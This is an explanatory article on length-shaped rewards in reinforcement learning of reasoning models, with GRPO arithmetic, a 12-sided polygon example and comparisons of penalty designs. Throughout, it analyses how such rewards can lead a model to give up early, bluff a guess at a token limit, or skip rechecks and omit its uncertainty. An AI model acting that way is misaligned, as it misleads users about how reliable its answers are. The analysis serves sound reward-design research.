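# Length-shaped rewards and the incentive to give up early or hide uncertainty

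## Why developers reward shorter reasoning, and what may go wrong

A length-shaped reward is a training signal for a language model that depends on both the length of the model's response and whether its answer is right. The most common form is the length penalty, which reduces the reward for longer responses. Developers apply it to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, mostly to make them cheaper and faster to run. However, the penalty may also teach a model to stop too soon on hard problems, or to guess without saying that it is unsure.

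### How reasoning models learn

*Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) defines a reasoning model as one that outputs intermediate text working through the question step by step. This text is called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. A response is one complete attempt at the question, including both the trace and the final answer. Developers measure length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI's o1 made such models popular in 2024, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek followed about four months later with R1 and a published training recipe.

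The training method is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model attempts a problem and a program checks its answer, using a symbolic algebra tool for mathematics and a compiler or unit tests for code. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and training makes the text of high-scoring responses more likely. The reasoning trace is not graded. Raschka reports that DeepSeek tried using the trace as a training signal for R1 and found that it did not help. Grading the outcome was enough for the model to learn to backtrack and correct itself.

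A bare score of 1 is not very informative, since on an easy question nearly every attempt earns it. Group-relative training, usually called GRPO after its best-known version, handles this by sampling several responses to the same question and scoring each against the rest. Each response gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r} \qquad \text{or, in some versions,} \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

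Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. A positive advantage makes a response more likely in future, and a negative one less likely. If two of five responses are right, the mean is 0.4, so the right ones get +0.6 and the wrong ones −0.4. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.49, gives +1.22 and −0.82. If all five are right, or all five wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the version that only subtracts the mean.

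This arrangement does not penalize length. As *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out, a correct answer gets the same reward at 50 tokens as at 2,000. On a hard problem, a response that tries a second approach or rechecks its arithmetic is more likely to end up right. Longer responses therefore tend to score above the group mean, and training reinforces them along with any padding they contain. Models carry the habit over to questions that do not need it, and the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) describes long and redundant reasoning even on trivial questions. Researchers call this overthinking, which means continuing to reason after it stops improving the answer.

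### Cost, delay and effort settings

Reasoning tokens cost money and take time to generate. Dartmouth's *How do I set the degree of "reasoning" when using REASONING models?*, a help page for the college's users, warns that these tokens count towards the bill even when the interface hides them. *Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026), a report on a 15-billion-parameter model from the software company ServiceNow, gives cost and latency as the reasons to shorten traces. Token use can differ greatly even between models of nearly equal skill. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists an average of 25,000 tokens per response for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and 15,000 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, with scores of 96.1% and 95.0%.

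In 2026 developers commonly let users control part of this trade-off through a reasoning-effort setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026, came in three sizes with roughly five or six settings each, and Docker's documentation gives the range as "none" to "max". Some models start at maximum effort. Moonshot announced K3 on its product site with maximum effort switched on and low and high modes to follow (Kimi, 2026). The hosting service Tinfoil lists Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 as models that always reason and start at "max".

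*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes DeepSeek's effort setting, a number from 1 to 100 stated at the top of the model's instructions. During training, a lower number meant a larger penalty per reasoning token. The public interface offers three levels: low (50), high (75) and max (100). The paper also reports that raising effort from 25 to 100 made the average response 2 to 3.1 times as long on each of eight benchmarks. Accuracy rose by only 1.3 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems, it rose from 25.3% to 65.6%, while responses grew from 29,100 tokens to 86,100.

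So shortening the reasoning does almost no harm on some questions and severe harm on others. A user who chooses low effort has at least asked for that tradeoff. But a length-shaped reward could conceivably produce a model that behaves the same way when the user has asked for its best work.

### Who is known to use length penalties

A length penalty lowers the reward for long responses but leaves the length up to the model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls this a soft constraint. Several developers have stated in writing that they use length penalties.

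Moonshot was an early user of length penalties. The *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* (2025) lists one among its methods for turning long-reasoning models into short-reasoning ones. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reproduces the formula, which gives the shortest response in a group a bonus of 0.5 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong, and subtracts 0.5 from the longest whether it is right or wrong. A year later, Moonshot described a different scheme for token efficiency that alternates between training with and without a token budget. Applied to the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking model, it cut output by 25 to 30% with little effect on benchmark scores.

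DeepSeek gave each of the three reasoning modes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) its own length penalty and context window (the amount of text the model can handle at once), then moved to the sliding scale of V4.1. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes an effort setting combined with a penalty proportional to length, which also applies to failed attempts. ServiceNow's penalty starts only near the maximum length, and for correct responses it weakens as the problem gets harder. *FrogNano* (2026), on a small coding agent, applies its length penalty only to successful attempts, so that failed exploration isn't penalized for length. These differences matter because they determine how much a failed attempt is penalized.

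Less is publicly known about whether closed laboratories reward shorter reasoning. OpenAI writes that its GPT-5 reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognize their mistakes, which could be true with or without a length penalty. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and concluded that closed developers optimize for fewer tokens to cut costs. That conclusion is a guess based on the models' outputs, which can be short for other reasons. For example, *DeepSeek-V4* explains that if the training system restarts interrupted responses from scratch, short ones survive more often, so the model drifts towards shorter responses even when the reward doesn't depend on length.

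Effort settings are weak evidence of a length penalty too. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary, Moonshot trained separate teacher models for K3 at three reasoning intensities and distilled them into one. A length penalty could produce such teachers, but so could different token limits or example data.

The published experiments in Zhu and Li's table of training methods for shorter reasoning usually use models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Beam has about 500 billion, of which about 23 billion are active for any one token. It remains to be shown whether side effects found in small models also appear in large ones, or the reverse.

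### Five responses to one problem

The following problem has a tempting wrong answer. How many regions do all the diagonals of a regular 12-sided polygon divide its inside into?

A regular 12-sided polygon has 54 diagonals, and 495 pairs of them cross inside it. The polygon starts as one region. Each diagonal adds one more, and each crossing point where $k$ diagonals meet adds $k-1$. If no three diagonals met at a point, there would be 1 + 54 + 495 = 550 regions. But three or more often do, and the main work is finding where. Two diagonals meet at 228 points, three at 60, four at 12, and six at the centre, so the correct count is 1 + 54 + 228 + 120 + 36 + 5 = 444.

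Suppose a model with a limit of 16,000 tokens produces these five responses (the lengths are invented):

| Response | Tokens | How it ends | Score for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Full solution | 14,000 | "444", after sorting all the crossings | 1 |
| B. Cut-off trace | 16,000 | Halfway through the sorting, with no answer | 0 |
| C. Quick guess | 400 | "550" | 0 |
| D. "I don't know" | 700 | No number | 0 |
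| E. Hedged answer | 9,000 | "Probably 444, but I did not recheck the triple crossings" | 1 |

Response B was truncated, meaning that a token limit cut off its reasoning. The model did not choose to stop and may have been a few lines from reaching 444, but the response still gets zero, the same score a nonsensical answer would get. *DUET* (2026) cites earlier work in which fixed limits of this kind pushed models towards premature, low-effort outputs. Other papers use "truncated" differently. In *FrogNano*, a "truncated" attempt solved the task but hit a limit, and it earns half marks. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* uses "truncated reasoning patterns" for cases where the model itself stops early.

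In response D, the model abstains, which means it declines to answer because it does not know or because nobody could answer the question as asked. In E, the model hedges, which means it gives an answer while saying that the answer may be wrong. The checker reads only the number 444, so E scores the same as A. If E had ended "probably 550", it would have scored the same as C, even though only E would have warned the reader.

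Giving up is harder to identify because it is not visible in any single response. It means ending work on a problem that the model would have had a fair chance of solving had it continued. Whether C and D are examples depends on how often the same model reaches the correct answer, 444, when it keeps going. If it does so in four out of ten attempts that run to a natural finish, both C and D are examples of giving up, and D understates the model's ability. If it never reaches 444 in a hundred attempts, neither is an example, and D accurately reports the model's limits while C is a bluff. The pass rate measures this as the share of sampled responses to a question that are correct.

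If the question were instead about an irregular 12-sided polygon in which no three diagonals meet at a point, C's same 400 tokens would give the right answer. The checker would then give C the same score as a careful solution, whether or not the model had noticed that the shortcut was safe. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), about a model that suggests search queries to shoppers, makes the general point that a trace may be short because the request was obvious or because the model guessed a popular query without using the input, and that a plain length penalty treats both cases the same.

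A reward based only on correctness therefore sorts five kinds of behaviour into two categories. Under group-relative training, B, C and D all receive −0.4, so no failure is favoured over another. If a length penalty also applies to wrong answers, C and D score higher than B only because they are shorter.

*HMPO* (2026) warns that a naive length penalty invites very short wrong answers, so it applies its own length reward only to correct answers. Moonshot reports that models it had trained under rigid token budgets often failed to use larger budgets they were later given for complex problems, and fell back on shortened reasoning. The company calls this length-overfitting and gives it as the reason for its alternating scheme, but provides no figures for how often it happened.

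Other results show no visible harm from shorter reasoning. ServiceNow's model scored higher than its starting point on four benchmarks, with reasoning traces 30 to 50% shorter. But the starting point was the model before any reinforcement learning, so the gain may have come entirely from other parts of the training, and the length term could even have reduced it. *side effects of length penalty in rl*, a small experiment posted on the LessWrong forum, has a better design because it includes a run with the penalty set to zero. Accuracy on AIME 2025 held up with and without the penalty, measured on one response per problem at each checkpoint.

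These are all measurements of accuracy, which counts only responses like A and E. Accuracy would stay the same if every D turned into a wrong C, or if every E lost its warning, but a user would notice both changes. Finding out which of the five responses a length-shaped reward makes more common requires at least a control arm, which is a copy of the model given the same training without the length term, and tests that count the different kinds of failure separately.

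## Working out what a length reward pays a model to do

A developer can work out part of a length-shaped reward's effect from its formula before training. To do so, the developer compares the average reward the model would get on a problem for continuing to reason, guessing, or saying "I don't know". Let $p(L)$ be the chance that the answer is right if the model reasons for $L$ tokens and then answers. Researchers can estimate this curve for a real model, but the comparisons below need only a few points on it. Where no source is named, the example numbers are invented and the arithmetic is not from a published paper.

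*DLER* (2025) writes the usual reward as a correctness score plus a length term. If the length term is a fixed penalty of $c$ per token, a response of $L$ tokens receives an average reward of $p(L) - cL$, where $p(L)$ is its chance of success. Another token therefore increases the average reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than $c$. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) proves a version of this rule and shows that a higher penalty never increases the optimal length.

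The proof assumes that each extra token helps no more than the one before. That assumption often fails for hard problems. In the 12-sided polygon problem, the chance of reaching 444 stays near zero until the model has sorted nearly all the crossing points, and then it jumps. Judged token by token, even the first step looks like a waste, so the useful comparison for problems like this is between a whole attempt and no attempt.

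### Charging every response

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and every token after the first 200 reduces the reward by 0.0001. A 4,000-token attempt then has a penalty of 3,800 × 0.0001 = 0.38. If it has a 30% chance of success, it earns 0.30 − 0.38 = −0.08 on average, while an instant wrong answer earns 0. The reward therefore favours writing down any answer immediately over making the longer attempt, which is giving up in the sense defined earlier.

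If an instant guess has a chance $g$ of being right, persisting pays when

$$p(L) - g > 0.0001 \times (L - 200)$$

If the guess has a 5% chance of being right, the 4,000-token attempt needs a 43% chance to earn the same expected reward. An attempt longer than 10,200 tokens loses more to the length penalty than a right answer earns, so guessing scores better even if the attempt is certain to succeed.

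Capping the length penalty helps only partly, because it can ensure that correct answers score higher than wrong ones without ensuring that trying scores higher on average than giving up. One of the rewards tested in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* subtracts 0.3 times the fraction of the token limit that the response used. The penalty never exceeds 0.3, so every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. But a full-length attempt with a 20% chance of success still averages −0.1, less than an instant wrong answer. Moonshot's length term for Kimi k1.5 has the same weakness if it is added at full weight. It subtracts 0.5 from the longest response in a group, so that response needs a better than 50% chance of being right to score higher on average than a short wrong answer.

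There is a good argument for penalizing length in failed attempts as well as successful ones. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, point out that a long response uses just as much compute when its answer is wrong, and they cite earlier findings that wrong traces tend to be longer than right ones. A developer who exempts failures therefore leaves much of the waste unpenalized. But the penalty per token also sets the chance of success below which a model gets more expected reward by giving up, and a penalty chosen to match computing costs may put that threshold where the developer doesn't want it.

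A charge can also run in both directions. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on a reasoning model trained over a decentralized network of computers, describes stating a target length in the prompt and subtracting an amount proportional to the distance from it:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} - \alpha\,|l_{\text{target}} - l|$$

With a target of 4,000 tokens and $\alpha$ = 0.0001, a 200-token guess loses 0.38 and a 4,000-token failure loses nothing. This removes the reward for quitting early but rewards padding on easy questions. Past the target, each further 1,000 tokens must still raise the chance of success by ten percentage points to offset the penalty.

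Under group-relative training, penalizing the length of every response also affects problems the model usually fails. When all the responses in a group are wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, so training reinforces the shortest wrong answer. At a pass rate of 10%, about 43% of groups of eight contain no correct response.

Making the length penalty very small doesn't help if the training also divides by the standard deviation. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* gives the example of a group of two wrong responses. The size of the penalty appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the shorter response gets +1 and the longer one −1 whether the penalty per token is 0.0001 or 0.000001. The paper's further claim that the advantage grows without limit as the two lengths converge is wrong. Its magnitude is always exactly 1 in a group of two, and it cannot exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$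 in a group of $G$, or about 3.9 for the groups of 16 that the paper used. But the advantage doesn't shrink as the two lengths converge, so a ten-token difference between two wrong responses counts as much as a difference of ten thousand.

### Charging only correct responses

The alternative is to charge a response for its length only if its answer is right:

$$R = \text{correct} \times (1 - \alpha f), \qquad 0 \le f \le 1$$

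Here $f$ increases with length, and $\alpha$ sets the largest possible penalty. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, use this form with $\alpha$ below 1, so a correct answer of any length gets a higher reward than a wrong one. They compute $f$ by comparing the response's length with the mean and spread of the lengths of correct responses to the same question, then passing the result through an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The penalty is therefore no larger for a problem whose solutions are all long than for one whose solutions are all short.

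Quitting now earns nothing, and any attempt with some chance of success earns more than nothing on average. The remaining temptation is a shortcut that is right less often but costs less. The most a shortcut can save is the whole charge, which happens when it has $f = 0$ and the full attempt has $f = 1$. It then pays if

$$p_{\text{shortcut}} > (1 - \alpha)\, p_{\text{full}}$$

At $\alpha$ = 0.4, a shortcut can earn more reward on average than a full attempt only if it keeps more than 60% of the full attempt's chance of success. For example, a full attempt that succeeds half the time earns at least 0.30 on average. A shortcut that succeeds 35% of the time can earn up to 0.35, while a 25% success rate is too low to earn more than the full attempt. For most shortcuts the threshold is higher than 60%. Under Arora and Zanette's curve, correct responses two standard deviations below and above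 the mean length earn about 0.95 and 0.65, so a shortcut between those lengths must keep about 68%.

A model trained with a length reward may still learn to give up a good deal of accuracy for shorter responses. Arora and Zanette argue theoretically that shortening need not reduce accuracy, but their argument assumes that the model can put all its probability on any single response and that every question has at least one correct response available. Such a model can always give the shortest correct response, so it never faces the choice between a short guess and a longer attempt that creates the risk of a shortcut.

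The model learns nothing from a group with no correct response, just as it would without a length term. This removes the incentive to keep failed responses short, without adding one to try for longer.

These protections depend on the cap on the length penalty. *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simpler reward with an uncapped penalty, which gives $1 - \gamma L$ for a correct answer of $L$ tokens and 0 for a wrong one. With $\gamma$ = 0.00005, a correct answer gets 0.8 at 4,000 tokens, 0.4 at 12,000, and less than a wrong answer beyond 20,000. If one response in a group of eight solves the problem in 25,000 tokens and the other seven fail, the solution gets a reward of −0.25 and an advantage of about −0.22, while each failure gets an advantage of about +0.03, so training pushes the model away from the only solution it found.

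Well before that point, the length penalty also encourages shortcuts more strongly on hard problems, which need longer attempts. A 4,000-token shortcut has a higher expected reward than a 12,000-token attempt if it keeps more than half the chance of success. Against an 18,000-token attempt, which earns only 0.1 when correct, it needs to keep only more than an eighth. This arithmetic supports Peng and colleagues' claim of a mismatch between penalty and difficulty.

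### Cutting responses off at a limit

*ThinkPrune* (2025) states a token limit in the prompt and clips the model's output at that limit before grading. A response that runs past the limit has no answer and scores zero. The reward does not depend on length within the limit.

Below the limit, the model has no reason to stop early, since more reasoning isn't penalized and may help. If a problem needs more reasoning than the limit allows, the model does best to reason almost to the limit and then submit a guess, because it can't be right without submitting an answer. The reward therefore encourages the model to bluff when it runs out of time, and gives no bonus for saying that it did.

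*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) describes a milder threshold. A correct answer longer than half or a quarter of the maximum length, depending on the mode, loses a fixed amount of reward. If the loss is 0.2, going over the threshold increases the expected reward when it raises the chance of success by more than a quarter of its value, for example from 40% to above 50%. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* argues that fixed thresholds are safe even when they apply to wrong answers, because the reward is flat on either side. They still favour failures below the threshold over failures above it, but this pressure stops once all the responses are below, whereas a per-token penalty continues to favour shorter responses.

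The table gives the rewards that four designs would assign to the five polygon responses from the previous section. The bounded charge uses $\alpha$ = 0.4, where $f$ is the fraction of the 16,000-token limit that the response uses.

| Response | 0.0001 per token above 200, on every response | Bounded charge, correct only | 0.00005 per token, correct only | Cutoff at 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
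| A. Full solution (14,000) | −0.38 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0 |
| B. Cut-off trace (16,000) | −1.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C. Quick guess, wrong (400) | −0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D. "I don't know" (700) | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E. Hedged answer, right (9,000) | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 1 |

Only the length penalty on every response ranks the wrong guess above the full solution. The group's mean reward under that penalty is −0.38, so the guess gets an advantage of +0.36 and the full solution gets almost zero. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) gives this problem as a reason to restrict length rewards to correct answers, since short wrong responses and long correct ones would otherwise get similar rewards. The cutoff instead gives the full solution the same reward as the guess.

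### Adding the option to say "I don't know"

None of the four designs rewards "I don't know" for being honest. To make it worth saying, a developer has to penalize wrong answers or reward abstention. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) derived the best rule for when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it, now called Chow's rule. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* states the rule as abstaining when the expected loss from predicting is greater than the loss from abstaining. For a question with one right answer, this means answering only when the chance of being right is above a threshold set by the losses assigned to wrong answers and to abstaining.

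Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses $w$, "I don't know" earns 0, and the tokens for an attempt cost $k$. The attempt earns $p - (1-p)w - k$ on average, which is above zero when

$$p > \frac{w + k}{1 + w}$$

With $w = 1$ and no length penalty, the threshold is 0.5. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) derive the same figure in *TIAR* for rewards of +1, 0 and −1. A total length penalty of 0.2 raises the threshold to 0.6, which makes the model abstain on questions it would get right 55% of the time.

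The threshold rises by $k/(1+w)$, so the length penalty matters less when the penalty for errors is heavier. At $w = 9$, the same length penalty of 0.2 raises the threshold only from 0.90 to 0.92. The effect is also smaller if the length penalty applies only to correct answers. The threshold is then $w/(1+w-k)$, or about 0.56 instead of 0.6 at $w = 1$.

All this assumes that the model decides whether to abstain before it starts reasoning, and always answers if it reasons. But it can also reason first and then abstain. By then it has already used the tokens and the length penalty applies either way, so the threshold for answering drops back to 0.5. Reasoning may also reveal whether the model can answer correctly. Take a type of question that the model gets right half the time, with $w = 1$ and $k = 0.2$. By the formula, it should abstain at once. But suppose that after reasoning the model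 is 90% sure on half of these questions and 10% sure on the rest. If it answers the former and abstains on the latter, its average reward is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.2. A model that learned to abstain straight away would miss this reward, and its abstentions would understate what it can do.

Davidov and colleagues formalize stopping partway through a trace. In their setup, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns a fixed reward between 0 and 1. The best policy abstains when the expected value of continuing, including the option to abstain later, falls below the reward for abstaining. They then study a simpler rule based only on the current chance of success. If the estimate of that chance is exact, the simpler rule never does worse than always answering.

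A model that abstains whenever its current chance of success is below the reward for abstaining can stop too soon. Suppose abstaining earns 0.3 and the current chance of success is 0.2, so the model abstains. If another 1,000 tokens were equally likely to raise that chance to 0.4 or lower it to zero, the model could generate them, then continue if the chance rose and abstain if it fell. Before any length penalty, this would earn 0.35 on average, 0.05 more than abstaining immediately. If the penalty for those tokens exceeds 0.05, stopping immediately becomes the better choice. On problems where a trace can look hopeless and then recover, even a modest penalty per token can make a model give up when it would otherwise have continued.

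### Why right-or-wrong grading pays for guessing

If wrong answers carry no penalty ($w = 0$), abstaining never beats a quick guess of the same length, because the guess might be right and otherwise scores zero, as abstaining does. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this central to its explanation of why models keep confidently stating falsehoods. The paper defines a binary grader as one that scores every response 0 or 1 and every abstention 0, and proves that abstaining is never the best response under such a grader, whatever the model believes about the answer. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it doesn't know. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper use binary grading. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues later made the case in *Nature*, in *Evaluating large language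 models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

The argument is about which response scores best, and training may not find that response. On a problem like the polygon, if the model's guesses are always wrong, right-or-wrong grading doesn't train it to guess instead of abstaining. It learns to guess from problems where its guesses are occasionally right. A length penalty on every response can even favour abstaining slightly, because few responses are shorter than "I don't know". That advantage disappears if the guess is just as short and has any chance of being right.

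Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the model's expected score only when its confidence is above $t$. This is Chow's rule solved for the penalty. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, and 90% needs 9. (For 75% the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) If an attempt also loses $k$ points for the tokens it uses, answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above $t + k(1-t)$, which is higher than the stated threshold.

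The penalty also has to suit the model's accuracy. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) work backwards from the rule to find the penalty at which answering and abstaining earn the same expected reward. This is $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's accuracy on the problems it answers. For a model that was right on 70.1% of the school mathematics problems it answered, the penalty is about 2.3. With a larger penalty, abstaining on everything would score higher than answering everything, though a model that could tell its good answers from its bad ones would score higher still by answering selectively. Models also don't reliably follow such rules when told them. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a test that put the penalty into the prompts of 11 frontier models, and *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at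 a threshold of only 10%.

Penalties for wrong answers don't encourage hedging, because the grader still ignores the warning in a response like E. If the length penalty covers the whole response, a 15-token warning lowers the reward by 0.0015 at the earlier rate of 0.0001 per token. Responses to one question differ by thousands of tokens, so this loss is relatively tiny, but no gain offsets it. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* the length term counts only the reasoning tokens, so a warning in the final answer would leave the reward unchanged.

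Doubt inside the reasoning trace incurs a much larger length penalty, because it usually leads to more work. Suppose a recheck takes 1,000 tokens and so lowers the reward by 0.1. It must raise the chance of success by ten percentage points to make up for that, but a model that is already 95% sure can gain at most five. The reward then favours skipping the recheck and not mentioning that it was skipped. Rewarding the model for disclosing its doubt would require a score that depends on its stated confidence as well as its answer.

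### What happens inside a group

Average rewards largely determine which responses training favours. Bottman and Oblomkov show this for groups that mix a safe response, which always receives the same reward, with a risky attempt, which receives a larger one when it succeeds but only sometimes does. If training subtracts only the group mean, it favours whichever has the higher average reward. They tested this in seven conditions across logic, code and school mathematics, and no run collapsed onto the safe response when the attempt had the higher average reward at the start.

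Some runs that started slightly below the threshold also recovered, because training raised the success rate before the attempts disappeared. Timing could matter in the same way for length penalties. Quitting is safer than making a long attempt, so a penalty introduced early might make long attempts rare before the model becomes good at them. The same penalty introduced later could be harmless. This is an inference from the paper's result, since the paper did not study length penalties.

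Peng and colleagues argue that the group mean itself causes trouble. Their claim is that wrong answers, which earn zero, drag down the baseline against which training judges a correct answer's length, so that correct answers are "over-penalized". They call this the dilution of the length baseline. For a group of $G$ responses, of which $n$ are correct with mean length $\bar{L}_C$, they rewrite the advantage of a correct response of length $L$ as

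$$A = \left(1 - \frac{n}{G}\right) - \gamma\left(L - \frac{n}{G}\,\bar{L}_C\right)$$

The last bracket compares the response with only a fraction of the average correct length, which looks unfair to long answers.

Suppose two of eight responses are correct, one at 4,000 tokens and the other at 12,000. With $\gamma$ = 0.00005, their rewards are 0.8 and 0.4, and the group mean is 1.2/8 = 0.15. Subtracting that mean gives the short correct answer +0.65, the long one +0.25, and each wrong answer −0.15. If all eight responses are correct and their mean length is 8,000 tokens, the mean reward is 0.6, so a 12,000-token response gets 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

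| | Two of eight correct | All eight correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | +0.65 | +0.20 |
| Correct, 12,000 tokens | +0.25 | −0.20 |
| Wrong | −0.15 | none |

The long correct answer gets a higher total advantage in the group with the wrong answers. The length part of its advantage falls from −0.2 to −0.5, as Peng and colleagues say, but the correctness part rises from 0 to 0.75 because most answers in that group are wrong. The gap between the short and long correct answers is 0.4 in both groups, because training subtracts the same number from every response in a group, which preserves their order and the distances between them. On average, this subtraction only scales the training update by a constant factor.

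The formula is right, but it shows only that wrong answers change how much training rewards being correct relative to being short, not that they make training harsher on long correct answers. When most attempts fail, training reinforces even a long correct answer, but when all succeed, it discourages any that are longer than average.

Peng and colleagues' own experiment fits this reading better than the claim of over-penalizing. When they put wrong answers back into the length comparison and kept the rest of their method, the average response grew from 3,248 to 3,973 tokens on the MATH benchmark and from 9,616 to 11,111 on AIME 2025. They attribute this to wrong answers weakening the pressure to be brief, which is hard to reconcile with their earlier argument. Accuracy barely changed on MATH (from 86.2% to 86.5%) and fell slightly on AIME (from 26.5% to 25.4%).

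Their method probably also helps on hard problems because it multiplies the length term by the group's pass rate, which is 0.25 in the first example. With the penalty strength at 0.3, one of the values they tried, the gap between the two correct answers falls from 0.4 to about 0.07, compared with about 0.28 without the pass-rate factor.

A long correct answer can still get a negative advantage, because shorter correct answers earn higher rewards and raise the group mean. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example in which a long correct answer's advantage falls from 1 to −0.17 once a length penalty applies. Wrong answers, which get zero reward, lower the mean and make a negative advantage less likely. Pushing the model towards a short solution does no harm on a problem that has one, but it may make the model less inclined to reason at length on problems with no short solution.

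Pan and colleagues similarly worry that a higher reward for "I don't know" raises the group mean and so weakens the signal for correct answers. In a group with one correct answer (+1), three wrong ones (−1) and four abstentions (0), raising the reward for abstaining to 0.5 lowers the correct answer's advantage from 1.25 to 1.0. The wrong answers' advantage also falls, from −0.75 to −1.0, so the gap between right and wrong stays at 2 and only abstention's position relative to them changes, as intended.

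Dividing by the standard deviation alters the balance because it changes how much each group counts. If four of the eight correct responses have 4,000 tokens and four have 12,000, subtracting the mean gives the shorter ones +0.2 and the longer ones −0.2, and dividing turns these into +1 and −1. A length penalty ten times smaller would still produce +1 and −1. On easy questions, which the model always gets right, training therefore favors brevity just as strongly however small the developer makes the penalty. Bottman and Oblomkov also find that this division shifts the threshold between safe and risky responses. DeepSeek's version for V4.1 avoids the problem by only subtracting the mean.

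Standard GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its own length. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses the resulting bias, which favours shorter responses when the advantage is positive and longer ones when it is negative. Each token in a 16,000-token failure is penalized one-fortieth as much as each token in a 400-token failure with the same negative advantage. This bias exists even when the reward doesn't depend on length, so a model's responses may grow or shrink for reasons that don't appear in the reward formula.

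## Finding out how much reasoning a problem needs

A length penalty is harmless only where it removes reasoning that wasn't improving the answer. A developer can find out where that is by measuring $p(L)$, the chance of a right answer after $L$ tokens of reasoning, and seeing where it stops rising. *ShorterBetter* (2025) defines a question's optimal reasoning length as the shortest length at which the model reliably gives a good enough answer. This length depends on the model as well as the question. *Critical Thinking* (2025) found a distinct best length for each combination of task and model, and these lengths were longer for reasoning models than for ordinary instruction-tuned ones.

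### Why long responses are so often wrong

Wrong answers from reasoning models tend to be longer than right ones. When Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 on the AIME 2024 contest for *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, wrong responses used 225% more tokens on average than right ones.

Hard problems cause both long traces and errors, so a model's long responses can be wrong more often than its short ones even when shorter reasoning would have been less accurate. Suppose a model uses 2,000 tokens on each easy question and gets 95% of them right, and uses 12,000 on each hard question and gets 40% right. If it could solve only 5% of the hard questions with 2,000 tokens, shortening its long responses to that length would make it much less accurate.

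Comparing several responses to the same question removes this confound. *Sample More to Think Less* (Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues, 2025) did this on AIME 2025 with Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. In 72% of the questions that had both right and wrong responses, the longer responses were more likely to be wrong. The contest has only 30 questions, so that is at most about 21, and chance alone would produce the same result in roughly half of the questions with mixed responses. The model's training also rewarded long correct answers less than short ones, which may have caused part of the pattern.

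Shrivastava and colleagues also grouped the questions by difficulty and compared responses of different lengths within each group. On hard questions, most models did best at about 12,000 to 16,000 tokens and worse beyond that. However, each group had only seven or eight of the 30 questions, and the questions within a group still differed in difficulty, which partly confounds the comparison.

Even on a single question, a response may be long because the model made a mistake. In the polygon problem, a model that misses a triple crossing may notice that its totals don't match and go back to look for the error. If it never finds the error, the response is long and wrong, but stopping it earlier would only have produced a wrong answer sooner. *Critical Thinking* suggests this explanation for its own results, since long traces often contain backtracking and incorrect steps.

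Wang and colleagues propose that models sometimes fail because they drop good ideas too quickly, which the researchers call underthinking. Underthinking differs from giving up as defined earlier, because the model keeps working on the problem but switches approaches. In their study, wrong responses switched approaches 418% more often than right ones. The researchers also split each response into separate lines of thought and asked two other models, which could see the correct answer, whether each line could lead to it. Over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one line that passed this check.

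The 70% figure is weaker than it looks. In a check, the judging method approved about 18% of lines of thought that had ended in wrong answers. If these errors were independent, a response with six bad lines of thought would have a 70% chance of containing at least one that was approved. The paper's main example has 25 lines of thought.

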